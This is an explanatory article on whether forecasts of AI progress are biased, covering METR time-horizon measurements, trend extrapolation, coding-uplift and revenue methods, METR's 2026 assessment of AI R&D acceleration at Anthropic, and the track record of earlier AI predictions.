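# Are forecasts of AI progress biased, and how credible are predicted slowdowns or halts?

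## What a forecast of AI progress says, and what would count as bias in it

A forecast of AI progress, which people in the field call a timeline, is an estimate of how quickly AI will improve and when it will reach a stated level of ability. Governments, companies and researchers use timelines to decide how urgently to prepare. Every timeline includes a judgement about whether something will slow progress before AI reaches that level. The cause could be a technical barrier, which is a limit on inputs or methods that slows progress without anyone choosing it, such as a shortage of chips. It could also be a decision by companies or governments to hold development back.

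In November 2026 forecasters disagreed widely about how fast AI would progress and whether that progress would be interrupted. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, said that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance somewhat under one half, and noted that companies or governments might limit the pace or pause development. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) argued that the trend charts behind such forecasts badly overstate what AI does in real work. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had given a technical reason for doubt in an interview that the newsletter Understanding AI discussed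 in autumn 2025. He expected language models to need one major change in how they learn, and then three to five more.

The dispute is about whether predicted technical or political interruptions to AI progress are credible, and whether the reasoning about them is biased, especially on forums such as LessWrong and the EA Forum, where much of the argument takes place. Bias could favour either rapid or slow progress, and is hard to recognise in either direction until it is clear what a forecast is about.

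### Four meanings of "progress"

"AI progress" can mean at least four quantities. The most common is the score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. SWE-Bench Verified, for instance, has 500 programming problems from real software projects.

A second quantity is the time horizon, used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that an AI completes with a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

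Long horizons are also hard to measure precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, wrote for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. Test tasks also differ from ordinary work. Naam calculates that 80% horizons inferred from general benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI finds in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as those Google finds. The exact multiples deserve little weight, because they depend on a conversion from one index to another. It is plausible that horizons are longer on benchmarks, though, because test designers favour tasks that a machine can mark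 as right or wrong.

The remaining two quantities are how much people use and pay for AI, and how it affects economic output, productivity and jobs.

A forecaster can overestimate progress on one of these and underestimate it on another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed 421 people's survey predictions for the end of 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, graded both personal forecasts and other people's. The table compares the survey's median answers with Todd's own predictions.

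| Measure | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems (SWE-Bench Verified), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too slow | Epoch AI |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath), end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Far too slow | Todd |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 6 hours | On track in October 2026 | About right | Todd |
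| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow | Epoch AI |
| Annualised revenue of frontier AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Open in October 2026 | Perhaps too fast | Todd |
| Growth and employment by late 2026 | No large effect | No large effect | Right | Todd |

The survey's respondents underestimated revenue even though they were unusually bullish, with half expecting machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The miss was partly due to an outdated starting figure in the questionnaire. Epoch AI calculated that a current figure and threefold growth, the high end of what respondents assumed, would have given $19.2 billion, still far below actual revenue.

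The scenario *AI 2027*, a detailed story of rapid progress from April 2025, was also too high on some measures and too low on others. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that the scenario had put SWE-Bench Verified at 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%, and OpenAI's revenue at $18 billion, when the company reached about $20 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that actual progress had moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that figure to about 75%. The original figure came from averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75% or 84%, depending on the type of average. Whether a forecast is judged "too fast" can thus depend on how the grader weighs the measures.

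A forecast of AI's economic effects may have little bearing on a forecast of its abilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models and checked by staff, separates three stages: a capability exists, people deploy it, and society changes measurably. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues also cite this 69-year gap as a framing effect, in which a change of wording changes the answer, so not all of it can be read as a belief that adoption will be slow.

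### Slowdowns, halts and delays in adoption

A slowdown is a lasting fall in the rate at which AI abilities improve, whatever the cause. A halt means that development of more capable AI stops because of a law, an agreement or a company decision. Pacing, the usual word in the 2026 debate, means deliberately slowing development without stopping it. A delay in adoption means that AI keeps improving but businesses take years to use it.

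In a slowdown, benchmark scores and time horizons would rise more slowly. After a halt, the best systems would stop improving, but revenue might keep growing as firms found uses for existing models. A delay in adoption would slow growth in revenue and productivity, while benchmark scores would rise as before.

The standard precedent for delayed adoption is the electric motor. Manufacturers began selling it in the 1880s, but factories did not widely use it until the 1920s because owners had to redesign buildings that ran every machine from one central shaft. Understanding AI applied that history to a much-quoted finding that 95% of corporate AI trials brought little or no return. That figure was for custom-built business tools. Trials of general-purpose models such as ChatGPT led to successful use about 40% of the time. These results are evidence of how hard it is to fit AI into a company,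 but only weak evidence that the models are about to stop improving. Karpathy's claim about learning methods concerns the models, so it needs separate support.

### Dates, probabilities and conditions

A timeline ideally gives a probability for each possible date, so a single year is a poor summary of it. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, while their medians were somewhat later. The medians were later because human-level AI could arrive decades after the most likely year but could not arrive before the forecast was made. If human-level AI does not appear in 2027, that alone will not show that the forecast was badly reasoned. Cotra's forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 is easier to grade. Its median is 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than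 about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

Forecasts also differ in which futures they cover. An unconditional forecast covers all of them, including those in which governments step in, while a conditional forecast covers only those in which a stated condition holds. The November forecast from Lifland and colleagues is conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development. If governments stopped development in early 2027, the forecast would no longer apply, and its failure to come true would not be evidence for or against it. An unconditional forecast from them would have to allow for the chance of such a stop. Readers can easily miss the condition because it is in the body of the post but not in its title, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. Lifland and colleagues want the condition to fail, since they call for an industry-wide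 pause.

Conditional forecasts are more useful than unconditional ones for choosing policies. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening knows little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. They recommend asking how timelines would differ under different policies.

### What would count as bias

Directional bias in forecasts of AI progress is a tendency to predict progress that is too fast, or too slow, that better reasoning could have removed. One wrong forecast cannot establish bias, because a single error does not show a tendency and may not reflect poor reasoning. If a careful forecaster gives many events a 30% chance, about three in ten of them should happen.

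That match between stated probabilities and how often events happen is calibration. It is a property of a set of forecasts, and nobody can read it off one of them. To grade individual forecasts, statisticians often use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose that one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 40%, and the event happens. The first scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. Had the event not happened, they would have scored 0.01 and 0.16, and the first would have done better. Over many similar questions, the forecaster who says 40% comes out ahead only if the events happen more than a quarter of the time.

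In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, respondents gave median probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65% that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for cybersecurity, for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, an average of about 0.26, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three related questions about one company in one year are far too few to judge the forecasts by. We also can't tell from them whether the forecasts were biased too high or too low, because all three events happened, and any probability below 100% looks too low once the event has happened. A test for bias has to include events that did not happen and compare the average stated probability with the share of events that did. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field still lacks enough resolved forecasts to assess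 calibration.

Errors on related questions also tend to occur together. Todd recalls that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last or fall back to the older rate. Todd often forecast halfway between the two, which was defensible at the time, but the faster trend held. Several forecasts were therefore too slow for the same reason, and they should count as closer to one miss than to several. Todd also reports a mistake that better fits the definition of bias. Todd had not fully appreciated that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Anyone who expects the next step to be from 10% to 12% will keep forecasting too little progress, and reading the scale correctly would remove the error.

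Revisions to a forecast can also be checked for bias. A forecaster who expects next month's evidence to bring a date forward should bring it forward now, so others should not be able to predict the direction of a good forecaster's revisions. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, stressed that they revise in both directions. In that update, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could take over a company's software engineering moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. Part of the change came from new measurements and a faster estimated trend. Another part came from Kokotajlo cutting, from three years to one, the 80% time horizon that such AI would need, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. That adjustment may have been correct, but it leaves more room for bias because no measurement determines how far an impression should move the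 requirement.

### Inside and outside views

Each side of the debate accuses the other of looking at the wrong evidence, often in terms that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised. The inside view is reasoning from the details of the case, while the outside view is reasoning from how similar cases turned out. A family estimating how long a new kitchen will take uses the inside view when it adds up the days for each job, and the outside view when it asks how long the neighbours' kitchens took.

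Sceptics and people who expect rapid progress both use both methods. People who expect rapid progress take an outside view when they extend AI's own record of improvement, and an inside view when they argue that AI now speeds up AI research. Sceptics take an outside view when they point to the slow spread of electric motors and personal computers. Karpathy takes an inside view when he objects that reinforcement learning, the technique behind recent reasoning models, scores thousands of words of reasoning by whether the final answer was right, so the model learns very little from each attempt.

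The 2025 survey results don't show which method works better. On Cybench, Epoch AI suspects that respondents went wrong partly because they focused on how hard the test looked and neglected the existing trend. On SWE-Bench Verified, respondents forecast too high a score, even though they had sensible specific reasons to expect high scores, including that companies tune their models for that test. They also appealed to a general pattern that benchmark scores quickly approach the maximum once they begin to climb.

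The choice of which past cases count as similar matters a lot. The history of electric motors is about adoption, so it is far more relevant to forecasts of revenue and productivity than to forecasts of benchmark scores. Even for revenue and productivity, the comparison may be misleading. Sarma and colleagues note that companies can distribute software almost instantly, and that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch.

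## How extending a trend produces a date

Most dates in the 2026 debate come from a simple procedure. The forecaster picks a measure of AI ability, works out how fast it has grown, decides what level would matter, and calculates when the measure would reach that level if it kept growing at the same rate. Many of these forecasts use METR's time horizon as the measure.

### How METR measures a time horizon

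Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Among the longest was an eight-hour job of speeding up a program that tests trading strategies. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and AI systems then attempted each task about eight times. For each system, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

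*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the chance that the system completes a task, *t* is the time a person needs to complete it, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The chance of success is therefore 50% when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Over that period it doubled about every 207 days, or seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

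An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies widely from task to task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not how long the AI works. An AI is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes.

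### From a growth rate to a date

If the horizon is now *H*₀ and doubles every *d* months, the time it needs to reach a target *H*\* is

*t* = *d* × log₂(*H*\*/*H*₀)

Kwa and colleagues set the target at one month of work, or 167 hours. In August 2025 the best horizon was about 3 hours, so it had to grow 56-fold to reach the target, which takes log₂(56) ≈ 5.8 doublings. That growth would take 23 months if the horizon doubles every four months, which gives July 2027, or 41 months if it doubles every seven months, which gives January 2029.

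Errors in the starting point shift the forecast date relatively little, because the date depends on the logarithm of the starting horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The date can depend much more on which years the forecaster fits, what level they aim for, and what shape of curve they draw.

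METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the trend with 228 tasks. The table applies its doubling times, which depend on the years fitted, to the same starting point of 3 hours in August 2025.

| Models fitted | Doubling time | Months to reach 167 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 37 | September 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 25 | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 | January 2027 |

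Later results fall between the lower two rows. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. Growth from 3 hours to 40 in 15 months is one doubling every four months. The comparison is rough because METR had added much longer tasks in the meantime. Changing the tasks can change the trend, as when the January revision cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

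This choice affected Cotra's median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because recent growth might be faster. A forecast based only on the recent years would have been more accurate.

Kwa and colleagues gave two reasons for choosing a month as the target. An AI that outperformed most experts who had a month to do a task would be able to write large applications and make scientific discoveries, and a month is also roughly when new employees start to be useful. Both reasons are plausible, but neither shows that anything in particular happens at 167 hours, the length of a working month. A target of one working year would add 3.6 doublings, which would take 14 months at the faster rate and 25 at the slower.

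The date also depends on the required reliability and on whose working time is used to measure the tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were one-quarter to one-sixth as long as 50% horizons. By the calculation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), once the horizon has doubled twice, AI will have an 80% success rate on tasks where its rate is now 50%. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. An AI with a one-month horizon might therefore do work that takes a newcomer a month but an experienced colleague between two days and a week.

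From a starting point of 40 hours, a month of work is only about two doublings away, which would take seven months at the November rate and 14 at the old one. The choice of years now changes the date for this target by only seven months, and most of the disagreement is about what reaching it would mean.

**The date depends on the shape of the curve.** The formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long. If instead the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon grows from 3 hours to 167 in 18 months rather than 23. Any number of doublings would then take less than 40 months in total, so the horizon would pass every finite length by that point. Some forecasters expect growth of this kind because an AI that could do any task a person can, however long it took, would have no finite horizon.

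The curve might also flatten. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data up to November 2025 and found that growth had passed its steepest point on 6 June 2025. An S-curve levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. The best horizon at the time was around two hours, so their fit implies a ceiling of a few hours. Models passed that ceiling within months. Ge and colleagues had said that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and that they were not offering a rigorous forecast themselves. Their result supports METR's reason for rejecting S-curves, which is that tiny differences in the data produce wildly different ceilings before growth has visibly slowed. For the same reason, a good exponential fit cannot rule out a ceiling.

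### Coding speedup and revenue

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. They thought it unclear what time horizon such an AI would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, so they looked for measures with a clearer threshold.

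Their preferred measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that the gain, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. If the uplift is now *U*₀ and the Automated Coder needs *U*\*, the time to get there is

*t* = *d* × log₂((*U*\* − 1)/(*U*₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

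The current uplift is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, and using it moves the date to spring 2030. That figure comes from a METR experiment whose results Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) called unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Many developers had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speedup too small. An earlier METR experiment, from the first half of 2025, found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 20%.

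At the other extreme, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4x in April 2026. Such reports are probably too high. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and criticised its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, citing its own research on how poorly people calibrate such answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also treats a true fourfold speedup as very unlikely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a seemingly more objective measure, reporting that engineers produce eight times as much code per day, but acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

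Lifland and colleagues reply that exaggeration matters less if it is constant. If reports always doubled the true gain, the estimated doubling time would still be right, and the forecast date would be only one doubling, or five months, too early. The arithmetic is correct, but it is doubtful that the exaggeration has stayed constant while enthusiasm for AI inside the companies has grown.

Revenue, their other alternative, is easy to measure, but the forecaster again has to choose which years to extend. Todd (2026) found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an 8-fold annual rate in early 2026. A tenfold rise takes 24 months at the 2024 rate and 13 months at the 2026 rate.

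Kokotajlo got similar dates for the Automated Coder from time horizon, uplift and revenue, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than three separate forecasts would be, because all three methods feed into one model of how quickly AI research advances. The overall medians were also far apart, at November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

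### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November these forecasts shifted sharply towards earlier dates, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with staff equal to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI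 development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR depends on donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although it accepts free use of their models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

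The estimate fell to 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called this substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Employees' guesses in informal polls went as high as a 12-fold speedup, but METR gave them little weight because the employees had not spent long on them (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026).

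Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions.

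Anthropic's figures were close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reported that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

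Writers on LessWrong questioned whether AI had caused the acceleration in Anthropic's models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's models had also begun improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale training in reasoning. Nobody credited that change to AI doing research, because the AI systems of the time were too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so their acceleration could be the same one-off gain arriving later. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a single jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the points well.

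METR's report allows both explanations for late 2025, and its 80% figure refers to the acceleration still under way a year later. Its reasons for that figure are largely redacted. Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising faster, but they can't check how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what METR's estimate would imply. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms, so doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute to test ideas. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the algorithmic speedup. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra put the required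 labour speedup at 4 to 9 times, then raised it to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

That is close to the 12-fold figure from the employees' polls, as Cotra noted. The match supports the polls only modestly, because squaring makes the result very sensitive to METR's estimate. If AI has made overall progress only 1.3 times as fast, the same steps give a labour speedup of 2.1 to 2.6 times before the final adjustment.

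### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts of when AI would be able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers. They interpreted METR's estimates as meaning that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Under even the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%. They then tried several methods of estimating the new dates.

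| Method | Date for replacing all human AI researchers |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedup that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speedup per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
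| Simple model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| August model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7-fold effect | February 2027 |

All the authors settled on 2027 as the likely year, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI (AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks) would arrive before 2028.

The dates in the table are close together, but the methods share much of their evidence. They rely heavily on METR's estimate or on data and self-reports from Anthropic, so an error in either would move several of the dates in the same direction. The earliest date is the least secure because it comes from a model that had just failed a test, and the filter keeps only runs that were very unlikely under that model. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no firm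 conclusion. The dates became later when they also required runs to match a 1.2-fold effect in May 2026. The straight-line extrapolation is more persuasive because it gives 2027 without further acceleration, although it assumes that the recent rate is real and will last.

### Tests and real work

Real work often lacks the clear instructions and checkable answers of test tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a situation that changes while the AI is working, and found that among tasks of the same length, AI did worse on the messier ones. However, performance improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks.

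A forecast for messy work depends on both how long AI's time horizon is on that work and how fast it grows. If the horizon is a tenth as long as on clean tasks but doubles just as fast, AI will reach any given level on messy work 3.3 doublings later, which is about a year at the November rate. If it doubles half as fast, the gap will keep growing, and a date based on clean tasks will be a poor guide to real jobs. The evidence from Kwa and colleagues favours a constant delay, but even their messier tasks were scored automatically.

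METR's November update included work that depends more on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Designing good tests is part of AI research, so this is direct evidence against assuming that AI will soon replace every AI researcher. A single count of zero gives no growth rate, so it doesn't show that improvement is slow, and the next few rounds will be more informative.

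### Whether a long trend is likely to continue

Extrapolation assumes that growth will continue, and no one can tell from past data when it will stop. A common reply is that a long record of growth is evidence that it will continue. Sarma and colleagues note that extrapolation worked reasonably well for Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and that the relation between compute and AI performance has held over many orders of magnitude.

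A simple rule turns the argument into numbers. Suppose that a trend has lasted for a time *T*, and that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in its life. The chance that it lasts at least a further *t* is then

*T*/(*T* + *t*)

The horizon has doubled about every seven months or faster for 93 months, since February 2019. At that rate, it would grow from 40 hours to a full working year in about 40 months, and the rule gives a 70% chance that growth lasts that long. With the 3.6-month doubling time, it would get there in 20 months, but growth at roughly that speed goes back only to 2024, so the chance that it lasts long enough is 63%.

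The rule's weakness is that the forecaster decides when the trend began. If the forecaster dates it from Anthropic's acceleration in October 2025, there are 13 months of data, and the chance that it continues for another year falls to 52%. Today is also not a random moment in the trend, because people began to follow the horizon closely when its growth was already striking.

The horizon's record partly supports the argument, because growth continued but not at a constant rate. In early 2026 *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, predicted that growth would start to slow that year and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027, once companies could no longer scale up reasoning training so cheaply. By November there was no sign of a slowdown. But extending the seven-month trend from o3 in April 2025 would have predicted a horizon of about 11 hours by the autumn of 2026, when the actual figure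 was about 40 hours.

Ge and colleagues also showed mathematically how a long exponential trend can be misleading. If several technologies each follow an S-curve and their effects multiply, total progress can look exponential as long as a new technology takes off when an old one levels off, but it flattens after the last one. If this explains the trend, its length is evidence that researchers keep finding replacements, but the horizon data contain only one clear case, the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. A forecaster would learn more from what drives the growth than from how long it has lasted. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that if compute is the main driver, a slowdown in its supply could delay AI's ability to complete month-long tasks at 80% reliability by as much as seven years.

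## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Nobody can score the forecasts of November 2026 yet, but many older ones now have known outcomes. The founders of AI research expected human-level machines decades too soon. Since 2021, forecasters have more often made the opposite error, expecting AI to improve more slowly on tests than it did. Some forecasts from this period also predicted progress that was too fast, mostly in detailed scenarios and in claims by prominent people in the industry that gave specific dates.

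### Early predictions of human-level AI

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, lists dated claims by well-known researchers. In 1958 AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 a magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* notes that Minsky later disputed the quotation.

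Of the earlier forecasts that failed, Hans Moravec's used the method most similar to today's. In 1988 Moravec, a roboticist, reasoned that exponential growth in computing would produce computers with humanlike abilities by about 2010. Computing power did keep growing exponentially, but computers did not have humanlike abilities by then. The weak step was his inference from computing power to ability, and forecasts based on time horizons need a similar inference.

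A collection of failed predictions can't show how often predictions fail. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined a broader sample of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts, and to predictions that had already failed. This suggests that the predictions contained little information about when human-level AI would arrive.

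### Test scores from 2021 to 2023

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to grade because they have near deadlines and numerical answers. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*.

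| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, high school to postgraduate) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising what happens in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecasters had considered the actual results for mathematics and exams very unlikely. They had predicted a MATH score of just over 50% for June 2025. Steinhardt had thought that surprisingly high, but AI reached that level three years early.

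A lack of effort or a poor interface might explain some of this, but better-paid forecasters with better tools made a similar mistake. The prize for each question was only $5,000 across all four years, and the platform limited how much uncertainty people could express. Eli Lifland, who took part and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought a wider limit might have fixed the MMLU forecast but not the one for MATH. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast, made with software that didn't have that limit. The 2022 score of 50.3% was near the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

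The MATH result also shows how much a forecast's accuracy can depend on a single release. The score came from Google's Minerva model, which was released on the day the forecasts fell due. The best score before then was about 7%. If Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high, although the forecast for 2025 would still have been far too low.

Steinhardt then published personal forecasts for June 2023 and graded them in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The MATH score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU score at the 66th, so both were well within the expected range. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Steinhardt had also predicted where the gains would come from. Most of those sources did contribute, but the list left out training on more data.

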